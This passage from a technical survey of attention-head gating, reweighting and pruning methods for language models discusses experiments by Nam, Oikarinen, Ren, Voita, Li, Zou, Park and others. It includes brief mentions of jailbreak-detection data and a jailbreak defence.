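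The separation was far from clean, though. The task of turning a singular noun into a plural shows both outcomes:

| Singular to plural | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 98% | 98% |
| Gates trained to forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Gates trained to forget examples | 0% | 21% |

In the last row, accuracy fell by more than three quarters in the format that the gates should have protected. Nam and colleagues count performance with instructions as robust on three of the six tasks and performance with examples as robust on four. Neither was robust on the antonym task. They conclude that the two abilities may be separable at the level of heads, but that the heads for carrying out a task can overlap with the heads for understanding it.

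The loss function may cause some of these failures. Its term for the retained format can't fall below 0, but its term for the forgotten format can fall without limit. Suppose the probability of the correct answer in the forgotten format drops from 0.01 to 0.0001. The model was already getting the answer wrong, yet the loss falls by 4.6. This outweighs the increase of 1.5 from lowering the probability in the retained format from 0.98 to 0.21. A loss that stopped decreasing once the model had failed in the forgotten format might preserve the retained format better.

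Accuracy may have fallen to zero because the gates stopped the model from inferring a task from examples, or because they disrupted how it processes a long list of questions and answers. The instruction prompts also contained an example, so the experiment doesn't compare prompts with and without examples.

### Weights that can amplify a head

A gate can't make a head stronger than it is in the unmodified model. Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, removed this limit. They replace each head's output with

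$$\tilde o_h=(1+\beta_h)\,o_h$$

where $\beta_h$ can be any number. A value of −1 switches the head off, 0 leaves it alone and 1 doubles it. All the values start at 0, so training begins from the unmodified model. The loss is the usual negative log-probability of the correct answer plus a penalty on the size of the $\beta$ values, which discourages unnecessary changes. After training, $1+\beta_h$ can be multiplied into the head's block of $W_O$, and the model then runs at its normal speed.

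Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to adapt models to new classification tasks with few labelled examples, such as spotting a new kind of online attack. With little data, a method that trains many parameters can easily overfit. Reweighting trains 512 parameters in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,152 in Qwen3-8B, while the smallest version of LoRA trains 106,496 and 479,232 respectively.

They compared the methods on six datasets: film reviews, news topics, emotions in tweets, phishing links, toxic comments and jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The results below are averages over these datasets and four models, with ten random choices of training examples. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts how its parameters are distributed across the model during training.

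| Training examples | Reweighting | LoRA | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.95% | 68.27% | 71.22% |
| 30 | 79.83% | 77.32% | 77.47% |
| 100 | 82.68% | 83.05% | 82.70% |

With ten examples, reweighting was 3.7 points more accurate than AdaLoRA and 6.7 points more accurate than LoRA. The lead was gone by 100 examples, and the other methods did better with about 300 or more. The early advantage also varied by task. Reweighting reached 72.8% on toxic comments, compared with 64.8% for AdaLoRA, but scored 1.7 points below LoRA on news topics and 2.2 points below AdaLoRA on emotions.

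All the methods in this comparison benefited from an unusual form of training, in which each prompt contained ten labelled examples and the loss covered the model's prediction of every label, given the examples before it. When only ten examples were available, Oikarinen and colleagues shuffled them. On film reviews and phishing links, training this way improved accuracy by around 10 points over training on one example at a time. Without this form of training, none of the methods beat putting the examples in the prompt.

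That simple alternative deserves more attention than the comparison with LoRA suggests. The next table averages the detailed results for film reviews, news topics and emotions, all with ten examples.

| Model | Examples in the prompt, no training | With reweighting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 52.6% | 63.6% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.6% | 73.9% | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5% | 76.3% | −0.3 |
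| Qwen3-8B | 78.3% | 76.7% | −1.6 |

Reweighting helped the two weaker models but not the two stronger ones. Perhaps the stronger models already use examples well, so learning weights from only ten training examples corrects little and could make them worse. The three tasks in this table are common, so the pattern might not hold for toxic comments or jailbreaks.

Each weight belongs to one head, so Oikarinen and colleagues could see which heads training had changed. They examined Llama-3.2-1B after training with 100 examples and a penalty that leaves most heads unchanged. On phishing links, changing one head improved accuracy by about 2 points, and changing five improved it by about 4. Most of the affected heads changed for only one dataset, but two heads in layer 15 received large positive weights on all four datasets analyzed.

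They then changed these two heads by hand, leaving the other 510 alone. Switching both off reduced average accuracy on the four datasets from 70.68% to 66.81%, and doubling both raised it to 71.67%. This gain is small, but it required no training for the individual datasets. Learning all 512 weights separately for each dataset, from ten examples, gave an average of 74.2%. The experiment supports the idea that the two heads help with classification from examples in general. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested other pairs of heads the same way.

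A head in layer 14 received a much higher weight only on the phishing-link dataset. At the last token of a phishing prompt, it attends only to the word "Phishing" in the earlier examples, while its attention on other tasks is noisy. Oikarinen and colleagues think it specializes in detecting phishing. But it attends to that word whether or not the link being classified is harmful, so strengthening it may simply make the model more likely to answer "Phishing". That would improve accuracy if the model had been giving that answer too rarely.

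Reweighting heads for one task did little harm to others. With ten phishing examples, the other methods made Llama-3.2-1B worse at detecting phishing and at the other three tasks. With 30 examples, reweighting slightly improved the other tasks, while most of the other methods improved phishing detection but made the other tasks worse. If training often strengthens heads that help with examples in general, as the test on two heads suggests, it should also help somewhat with other tasks.

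*AttentionSwitch* (2026) uses a similar idea to defend models against jailbreaks. It jointly learns which heads to scale and by what positive factor. One variant learns a separate factor for each number in a head's output, which can change the output's direction as well as its length, but this didn't improve the results. Averaged over five models, the version with a single factor per head accepted 97.68% of harmless requests and rejected 96.57% of attacks, compared with 95.88% and 96.21% for the variant. The defence worked best with 20 to 30% of the heads scaled. With only 1% scaled, the model accepted slightly more harmless requests but was much easier to attack, so the relevant behaviour doesn't seem to depend on just a handful of heads.

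### Switching off heads to reduce confident errors

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (October 2026), Ren, Li and colleagues at RMIT University applied gating to a different problem: language models often give wrong answers with high confidence. They tried to find heads that contribute to such errors and switch them off.

They used four-option multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the model's preferred option as its confidence. They sorted the answers into four classes by whether they were right and whether the confidence was at least 0.5. For each class, they trained gates on up to ten questions, in the three stages that Nam and colleagues use. The target text was the model's own answer, right or wrong, so a facilitating head for the class of confident errors is one that helps the model give those wrong answers.

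Ren and colleagues then took as candidates the heads that facilitate confident errors and the heads that do not facilitate confident correct answers. They ranked the candidates by the larger of each head's two gates and set the top few to zero for all questions. To choose how many, they tried values from 1 to 20, allowing accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point, and settled on ten heads for Llama-3.1-8B and eight each for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

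They measured the result by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. A group with an average confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a gap of 0.1. The main comparison is with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same.

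| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, ten heads off | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, ten heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.1% | 61.2% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 57.5% | 57.7% | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 68.3% | 67.0% | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 73.6% | 73.1% | 0.120 | 0.096 |
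| SciQ (science) | 87.9% | 90.2% | 0.035 | 0.033 |

Calibration error was lower on all five benchmarks, both here and in Gemma-2-9B, and accuracy changed little. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On MMLU, for example, accuracy with ten heads off has a reported spread of ±6.3 points. Finding the heads took about a minute for Llama-3.1-8B, and the modified model needs no extra computation afterward.

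Whether the gates found the right heads is less clear. Ren and colleagues tested other sets of heads on MMLU:

| Heads set to zero in Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The ten selected heads | 61.2% | 0.049 |
| All that facilitate confident errors | 20.4% | 0.475 |
| All that do not facilitate confident correct answers | 23.9% | 0.152 |
| Both of these groups | 21.9% | 0.385 |
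| A random set of matched size | 21.1% | 0.433 |

Removing every head that facilitates confident errors reduced the model to guessing. Most of those heads must therefore do work that both right and wrong answers require, such as reading the question and choosing a letter. The heads that did not facilitate confident correct answers were also necessary. With at most ten training questions per class, a head can easily seem dispensable for those questions and still matter for others.

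The random set was probably about as large as one of the broad groups, because zeroing ten random heads out of 1,024 would not normally bring a model down to guessing. If so, the table shows that removing a few heads is safer than removing many, but not that the ten selected heads reduce calibration error more than ten others would, especially since the number of heads was chosen for low calibration error.

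Ranking heads by the larger gate also has the problem that heads with no effect can reach the top, because their gate is high in the retention fit. Heads that hurt the task, in Nam and colleagues' sense, have low gates in both fits, so they rank last. Ren and colleagues and the PyPI documentation use "interfering" for the pattern of heads with no effect (kept in one fit, dropped in the other), while Nam and colleagues call it irrelevant. When Ren and colleagues removed all the heads with this pattern for confident correct answers, accuracy on MMLU fell to 42.7%.

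Most of the improvement came from correct answers with low confidence, where calibration error fell by around 0.1 on MMLU. The reductions were consistent but smaller for confident errors, which were the method's main target.

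## Turning learned weights into a definite set of heads

Ren and colleagues trained a fractional gate for every head but ended with a set of ten heads to switch off. Many other uses of learned weights require a definite set. Pruning speeds up a model only if it removes heads completely, because a head with a gate of 0.01 takes as much computation as one with a gate of 1. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) made BERT about 33% faster and 24% smaller by removing more than 90% of its 144 heads. Activation patching also requires a definite set, because it either replaces a head's output or leaves it alone. Researchers also usually explain how a model does a task by naming particular heads.

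A researcher can round the weights after training, or design the training so that it ends with a definite set of heads. Rounding is simpler, but it can ruin the performance of a network that has adapted to fractional weights, as happened with the argmax step in DARTS.

### Rounding at a threshold

SITE's mixing weights can be rounded at a cutoff of 0.5. Heads with weights above the cutoff receive their full task embedding, and the others keep their own output. SITE's discretization gap is the difference in accuracy between the fractional and rounded weights.

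| Llama-3.1-8B | Fractional weights | Rounded weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 function-vector tasks | 90.02% | 88.9% | 1.1 points |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 58.04% | 55.7% | 2.3 points |

Both gaps are small, mainly because training had already brought most weights close to 0 or 1. Moving the cutoff to 0.3 or 0.7 would reassign at most the 100 to 200 heads with intermediate weights. Park and Rhee attribute the loss on the function-vector tasks to these heads. The loss varies by task. On the task of giving a word's last letter as a capital, rounding lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 87.7%, but it made no difference on the first-letter version.

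A threshold doesn't limit how many heads are selected. About half of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads pass SITE's cutoff. A researcher who wanted only 20 heads could take the 20 with the largest weights, but hundreds of weights are close to 1, and their order doesn't reliably show which heads have larger effects.

### Penalties and falling temperatures

An L1 penalty favours smaller sets by adding $\lambda\sum_h g_h$ to the loss, where $g_h$ is a head's gate or mixing weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that removing a head completely raises the loss by $c$, and that a partly open gate raises it by $c(1-g)^2$. With the penalty, the best gate is

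$$g=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{2c}\right)$$

At $\lambda=0.4$, the penalty removes a head with $c=0.15$ by setting its gate to 0, and a head with $c=1$ gets a gate of 0.8. Because the penalty also weakens useful heads, the researcher may have to train again without it to restore those heads' strength. A sigmoid gate never reaches 0, so it still needs a cutoff.

Annealing makes the weights more decisive without favouring small sets. It divides each score by a temperature $T$ before applying the sigmoid, and lowers $T$ during training:

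$$g_h=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_h/T}}$$

A score of 1 gives a gate of 0.73 at $T=1$ and 0.99995 at $T=0.1$. By the end of training, the gates are already nearly binary, so rounding them to 0 or 1 changes little. But lowering $T$ too quickly can lock in early mistakes. At a score of 1, the slope of the gate with respect to the score falls from 0.20 at $T=1$ to 0.0005 at $T=0.1$, so gradient descent has little chance to reverse the choice.

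### Random gates that can be exactly 0

The most direct way to favour a small set is to penalize the number of nonzero gates, known as the L0 norm. Unlike an L1 penalty, this doesn't weaken useful heads, since a gate of 0.8 adds as much to the penalty as a gate of 1. But the count stays constant until a gate reaches 0 and then jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, solved this problem for translation models by making the gates random. They drew each gate from a hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma had used in 2018 to prune individual network weights. For each batch of training examples, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for every head and computes

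$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{u}{1-u}+\phi_h}{\tau}\right),\qquad g_h=\min\bigl(1,\;\max(0,\;(1+2\epsilon)s-\epsilon)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\phi_h$ is the head's learned parameter and $\tau$ is a temperature. The first formula gives a number strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches the range so that it runs from $-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Here are four draws with $\phi_h=0$, $\tau=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$:

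| $u$ | $s$ | After stretching | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.059 | −0.029 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 1.085 | 1 |

The probability that a gate is exactly 0 follows from the same formulas:

$$P(g_h=0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\phi_h}\left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)^{\tau}}$$

With the settings above, $P(g_h=0)$ is 23%. Lowering $\phi_h$ to −3 raises it to 86%. This probability changes smoothly with $\phi_h$, so the training loss can penalize the expected number of open heads, through the term $\lambda\sum_h\bigl(1-P(g_h=0)\bigr)$, instead of the actual count. For three heads that are open with probabilities 0.99, 0.60 and 0.05, the expected number is 1.64.

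The randomness also discourages intermediate gate values. A head whose gate is closed in one batch and nearly open in the next gives later layers an unreliable input, so the model usually does better if the gate is consistently open or closed. Voita and colleagues found that almost all gates ended in one of these two states, although their penalty doesn't reward fully open gates. After training, they set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable.

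Voita and colleagues applied the gates to an English-to-Russian model whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, has six layers of eight heads. On a standard translation dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered quality by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, reducing the encoder to four heads lowered quality by 0.25 BLEU. They had already identified heads that attend to neighbouring words, to grammatically related words or to the rarest words in a sentence. A version with 17 heads still had heads for all of these functions.

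The encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, though, and some functions moved between heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The surviving set therefore shows how few heads the encoder can work with after adapting, not how many it used before pruning. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder, which writes the translation, fixed so that functions could not move there.

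### Keeping exactly k heads

The penalty strength $\lambda$ controls the number of heads only indirectly. When Li and colleagues tried Voita and colleagues' method on BERT, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11. At other settings, a higher $\lambda$ sometimes left more heads, and no value they tried left more than 117 of the 144 heads.

Their alternative, differentiable subset pruning, fixes the number $K$ in advance. Each head has a learned score, and training adds random noise to it to produce $r_h$. A softmax over these noisy scores makes a soft choice of one head. The method then lowers the scores of heads in proportion to how strongly they have already been chosen, applies the softmax again, and repeats until it has made $K$ choices:

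$$g_h^{(k)}=\frac{e^{r_h^{(k)}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j^{(k)}/\tau}},\qquad r_h^{(k+1)}=r_h^{(k)}+\ln\bigl(1-g_h^{(k)}\bigr),\qquad g_h=\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_h^{(k)}$$

If the first softmax chose one head with certainty, the logarithm would be minus infinity, and the next softmax could not choose that head again. Suppose four heads have noisy scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $K=2$:

| Temperature | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Total |
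|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2 |

The gates always add up to 2, but they identify two heads only at the lower temperature. (At high temperatures a gate can slightly exceed 1, as here.) Li and colleagues therefore lowered the temperature during training. The selection never settled without this annealing, but in an annealed run that kept 12 of BERT's heads, it stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the rest of the training improved the model with those heads.

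The method was tested on BERT, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on a German-to-English translation model with 72 heads. Training the model and the scores together gave the best results. BERT lost 5.5% in accuracy with 12 heads left, and the translation model lost 4.22 BLEU with four left.

Li and colleagues also learned scores for a finished model without changing its weights, which is closer to soft head selection. With 24 heads left, BERT's accuracy stayed above 70%, compared with less than 50% when they removed heads by Michel and colleagues' gradient scores. The translation model stayed above 20 BLEU, but it couldn't produce meaningful output when they used the gradient scores. Li and colleagues recomputed the gradient scores as they removed heads, so outdated scores can't fully explain the difference.

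The straight-through estimator is a simpler method that runs the model with each head either fully on or fully off during training. In Li and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as differentiable subset pruning until fewer than a sixth of the heads remained. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) used the estimator to find heads that help a model report changes to its own internal state.

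In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the model sees ten labelled words. The researchers either add a vector representing some concept to the model's hidden state at one word or change nothing, and the model has to name the affected position or answer "none". They searched for heads that influence whether the model reports any position at all, which they call gate heads. The name is unrelated to the learned gates above. In one search, they copied head outputs from a run with an added vector into an unmodified run to make the model report a position. In the other, they copied outputs from an unmodified run into a run with an added vector to make it answer "none".

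For both searches, they learned a score $s_h$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate head and patched the $k$ heads with the highest scores. The mask they trained is

$$m_h=\text{hard}(s_h)+s_h-\text{stopgrad}(s_h)$$

where hard$(s_h)$ is 1 for the top $k$ heads and 0 for the rest, and stopgrad makes backpropagation treat a value as constant. The last two terms cancel when the model runs, so the mask is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a gradient, so training adjusts $s_h$ as if the model had used it directly.

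Suppose $k=2$ and three heads have scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.49. The run patches the first two. If the gradient shows that patching the third would help more than patching the second, the third head's score rises faster and soon overtakes the second's. There is no discretization gap at the end because the model was already running with a definite set. But the gradient for an excluded head only estimates the effect of adding that head alone. If two heads work only together and both are outside the set, both gradients are zero, just as a patching scan would find no effect from either head alone. Randomly drawn gates avoid this problem because the gates for both heads are sometimes open at once.

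Zou and colleagues tried sets of up to 64 heads and settled on 32. This was the smallest size at which the learned sets clearly outperformed random sets of equal size from the same layers, in both directions and in all three models. On new test examples, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the learned sets had large effects:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
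| Share of all heads selected | 2.8% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Share of candidate heads selected | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| Reports a position, unmodified run | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Same run with 32 heads patched | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Answers "none", run with an added vector | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same run with 32 heads patched | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |

Zou and colleagues searched only four to eight middle layers in each model, where earlier measurements suggested that the decision to report a position forms. The selected sets are therefore a larger share of the candidates than of all the heads in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the search chose 32 of 128 candidates. A wider search in Gemma, which added nine earlier layers, supports the restriction to middle layers. If 32 heads were chosen at random, about 18 would fall in the added layers, but the learned sets had only five and two there.

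Selecting heads to produce a report and selecting them to suppress one also gave different sets of 32. The two sets share 18 heads in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 18 in Gemma, well above the roughly five in Qwen and eight in each of the others expected for random sets from the same candidates. About half of each set still depends on the direction, so a list of heads needs to be reported with the intervention that produced it.

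### Sampling sets without gradients through the model

Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV), which Huang and colleagues designed in 2024 for models that process images and text, also tests definite sets of heads. Like SITE, it inserts task embeddings, but only with weights of 0 or 1. It learns a probability for each head by sampling sets of heads and adjusting the probabilities with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes successful samples more likely.

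In a common form of REINFORCE, the estimated slope of the loss for a head's score is

$$(\mathcal L-b)(m_h-p_h)$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss with the sampled set, $b$ is the average loss of recent samples, $p_h$ is the head's probability and $m_h$ is 1 if the sample included the head and 0 otherwise. Suppose two heads each have a probability of 0.5, and a sample with only head A has a loss of 1.2, compared with an average of 2.0. The slope is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4 for A and −0.8 × (−0.5) = +0.4 for B. The update makes A more likely and B less likely, even if B would have helped too. Only many samples can separate the heads' effects, because each sample provides a single loss for all 1,024 of them. Backpropagation in SITE gives each head its own slope on every step.

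REINFORCE can optimize a score that has no gradient, such as the share of exactly correct answers, and it evaluates the same kind of binary set of heads that the final model uses.

Park and Rhee ran MTV on Llama-3.1-8B with task embeddings built the same way as for SITE. MTV averaged 74.0% accuracy over the 57 tasks, compared with 90.0% for SITE. Fractional weights explain little of this difference, since SITE still reached 88.9% with rounded weights, when it too could only replace a head's output or leave it alone. Most of SITE's advantage probably comes from its gradient search. However, Park and Rhee largely used MTV's default settings, so a longer or better-tuned search might have narrowed the gap.

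### Patching SITE's sets

A small discretization gap shows that the rounded set works, but the excluded heads might work just as well. Park and colleagues tested this by inserting task embeddings only into the heads with low mixing weights. Accuracy fell below the zero-shot baseline, except on ANLI, where the baseline was already zero. Each group contains about half of the heads, so the number of patched heads can't explain why patching one group helps and patching the other hurts.

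They also tested whether a set selected for one task works for another. The question and the task embeddings came from the task being solved, and only the choice of heads came from the other task. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Task being solved | Its own heads | Heads from a similar task | Heads from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 85.6% | 86.2% (English to German) | 0.0% (find an organization in a sentence) |
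| English to German | 79.2% | 80.6% (English to Spanish) | 0.0% (find an organization in a sentence) |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 97.6% | 96.7% (first of three) | 1.0% (last of five) |
| Alphabetically last of five words | 85.2% | 50.0% (last of three) | 0.0% (first of five) |
| The one adjective among four verbs | 100.0% | 95.2% (one adjective, two verbs) | 10.0% (one verb, four adjectives) |

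Translation tasks can exchange heads with almost no loss, but exchanging heads between opposite tasks gives results worse than guessing. With the heads selected for "alphabetically first", the model never found the alphabetically last word, which a random choice among five words would find 20% of the time. The model was most likely picking the alphabetically first word, even though the embeddings came from examples of the opposite task.

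If so, the choice of heads controls where task information enters and also helps determine which task the model performs. Another test by Park and colleagues also suggests this. When they replaced the embeddings with random vectors and trained the mixing weights as usual, Llama-3.1-8B still reached 82.9% on the 57 tasks.

The heads selected by training on a task aren't always the best ones for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads selected for finding the alphabetically first of three words gave 52.9% accuracy on that task, while those selected for the five-word version gave 86.7% on the same three-word task. Longer lists may provide a clearer training signal, because a wrong rule is less likely to give the right answer by chance.

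These tests don't compare the learned half of the heads with a random half. Park and colleagues patched randomly chosen heads in a separate experiment, but they don't say how many. A random half might do fairly well. Across all possible random halves, each head receives its embedding half of the time, much like in SITE's starting state, which was already far more accurate than zero-shot prompting. The failures with heads from other tasks show that some large sets work very badly, but training had adapted those sets to a different purpose. Testing a random half would show how much of the 88.9% depends on choosing the right heads and how much comes from inserting task embeddings into any 500 heads.

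## Whether a large learned weight marks an important head

Rounding SITE's mixing weights, or keeping the heads with the largest gates, assumes that a larger weight means a more important head. DARTS makes a similar assumption about operations when it keeps the one with the largest weight on each connection. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* and found that it often fails.

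### Weights and measured strength in DARTS

Wang and colleagues measured an operation's strength by keeping only that operation on its connection, training the rest of the mixed network until its accuracy settled, and recording its validation accuracy. In a reduced search where every connection offered only a skip connection and a convolution, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of the 14 connections, but the convolution was stronger on seven. The larger weight therefore belonged to the weaker operation on at least five connections.

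Measuring every operation this way takes a lot of training, so they built architectures using a test that needs less. They removed one operation at a time from a connection, kept the operation whose removal lowered accuracy most, trained the network for a few more passes over the data, and moved on to another connection. With DARTS's usual operations, this reduced the average test error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.61%.

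The extra training between choices could have produced that gain. To check, Wang and colleagues kept the extra training but chose operations by weight, and the error was 2.85%. The better choices therefore account for about 0.24 of the 0.39 points.

They also repeated the search with all the operations on each connection fixed at equal weights, so that no weights were there to learn:

| CIFAR-10 test error | Choice by weight | Choice by removal | Choice by removal, equal weights |
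|---|---|---|---|
| Usual DARTS operations | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| Skip connection or convolution | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| Random noise or convolution | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |

Learning the weights helped somewhat in the usual search and not at all in the two reduced ones.

### How a skip connection earns a large weight

Wang and colleagues explain the large skip weights with an argument about variance. They assume that successive connections in a cell all estimate the same ideal output $m$, each refining the estimate it receives. To support this assumption, they swapped parts of trained networks. Swapping layers cut the accuracy of VGG, an image classifier without skip connections, from 92.7% to 9.8%, but lowered the accuracy of ResNet, which has skip connections, only from 93.9% to 83.2%. Swapping connections in a DARTS network lowered its accuracy from 88.4% to 81.1%.

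On one connection, let $V_s$ be the variance of the skip connection's error (its output minus $m$), $V_c$ the variance of the convolution's error, and $C$ their covariance. If the two weights must sum to 1, the mixture has the least variable error when

$$p_{\text{skip}}=\frac{V_c-C}{V_s+V_c-2C},\qquad p_{\text{conv}}=\frac{V_s-C}{V_s+V_c-2C}$$

With $V_s=1$, $V_c=4$ and $C=0$, the skip connection gets a weight of 0.8. Its error is usually smaller than the convolution's because it passes on a mixture that earlier connections have already refined, while a single convolution's output is further from $m$. If the incoming estimate improves until $V_s=0.25$, the skip weight rises to 0.94. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between skip and convolution weights widened as the network's accuracy rose.

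The large weight is therefore correct for the mixture. But a skip connection only passes on what other operations compute, so a network built mostly from skip connections computes little.

### Sharp minima and joint effects

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, had blamed the search itself. In the search that offered random noise or a convolution, DARTS chose the noise for five of the eight operations in one cell, even as the mixed network's validation error kept falling. They found that DARTS tends to end in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the architecture weights raises the loss steeply. Rounding moves the weights away from the minimum, so it raises the loss more when the minimum is sharp. Across 24 architectures, sharpness had a 0.867 correlation with test error. Stopping the search when sharpness rose reduced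 the error in the noise search from 6.95% to 4.17%.

Wang and colleagues' results don't rule this out, but they show that the fully trained network still contained a good architecture that selecting by weight did not find. Sharpness seems to be less of a problem for SITE, since rounding its weights lowers its score on the function-vector tasks by only 1.1 points.

Choosing operations by removing them one at a time can also mislead, because their joint effect can differ from their separate effects. In *Shapley-NAS*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) identified the operation on each of two connections in a trained network whose removal did the most damage. Removing those two together lowered accuracy by only 3.88 points, and removing a different pair did the most damage. They therefore scored each operation by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the operation's contribution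 over all possible orders of adding operations to the network one by one.

In both toy circuits from the section on one-at-a-time scans, this gives heads A and B 0.5 each. If either head suffices, whichever joins first adds 1 and the second adds 0. If the model needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1.

Xiao and colleagues compared Shapley values and DARTS weights with the true accuracy of 200 architectures on three image datasets. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.526, 0.474 and 0.357 for Shapley values and close to zero for DARTS weights. They estimated the Shapley values from ten random orders. For 1,024 heads, ten orders would take about 10,000 evaluations of the model.

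### What carries over to attention heads

Soft head selection avoids two causes of misleading weights in DARTS. Its heads don't compete under a shared softmax, and the frozen model can't adapt to the mixture during the search.

The core of the variance argument remains, however, because SITE still mixes two options inside each head. Suppose later layers work best when a head outputs $m$, and that departures from $m$ raise the loss by $k_h$ times their squared size. The number $k_h$ says how much the answer depends on the head. Let $V_o$ and $V_t$ be the average squared errors of the head's own output and of its task embedding, and $C$ the average product of the two errors. The best mixing weight is

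$$\alpha_h=\frac{V_o-C}{V_o+V_t-2C}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The factor $k_h$ has dropped out. With $V_o=4$, $V_t=1$ and $C=0$, the best weight is 0.8 whether $k_h$ is 1 or 0.001, although using that weight lowers the loss by 3.2 in one case and 0.0032 in the other. The weight shows how far the embedding is preferable to the head's own output. It doesn't show how much that preference is worth.

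The same is true of an unpenalized gate, which mixes a head's output with zero. Adding a penalty of fixed strength changes this, because the penalty can outweigh a small effect but not a large one.

### Learned weights on random vectors

SITE's weights could still identify the heads that carry task information if high weights were useful only on those heads. Park and colleagues tested this condition by replacing every task embedding with a random vector and training the mixing weights as before.

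| Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | No examples | Ten examples | SITE, random vectors | SITE, task embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 function-vector tasks | 9.85% | 76.76% | 82.90% | 90.02% |
| ANLI | 0.00% | 43.96% | 40.78% | 47.31% |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.96% | 36.47% | 34.39% | 38.78% |
| BBH | 16.41% | 47.17% | 50.46% | 58.04% |

On the function-vector tasks, random vectors provide 73 of the 80 points that SITE adds to zero-shot accuracy. They also beat putting ten examples in the prompt, both on these tasks and on BBH. Park and colleagues compare this version to BitFit, which fine-tunes only the constant terms a network adds to its internal values. Each random vector is a fixed signal, and training sets how much of it to add and how much of the head's own output to remove. With 1,024 such settings, training can find a combination that pushes the model toward the right kind of answer.

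Part of the gain may come from getting the model to answer in the right form. On ANLI, the model scores 0% without examples, while guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Any signal that gets the model to name a label therefore adds about 33 points. Random vectors score about 7 points above guessing and task embeddings about 14, so the embeddings' content accounts for about half of the gain over guessing on that test.

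A high weight on a random vector can't mean that the head carries task information. It may mean that the head's own output was interfering with the task, or that the random vector happened to point in a useful direction. Either effect can also produce a high weight on a real task embedding.

In SITE's patching tests, heads chosen for one task failed on an opposite task, which shows that the weights depend on the task. But weights trained on random vectors would also depend on the task, since training fits them to the task's answers. A more direct test would compare the weights trained on real embeddings with those trained on random vectors, head by head. Heads with high weights only for real embeddings would be better candidates for carrying task information.

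### Heads that change roles between runs

Nam and colleagues trained their gates ten times for each model and task, with different random seeds. Over all tasks, 84.0% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one run, but few did so in every run. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten runs | Interfering in at least one |
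|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Commonsense questions | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

On syntax, 68.5% and 59.2% add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads were labelled as helping the task in one run and as hurting it in another.

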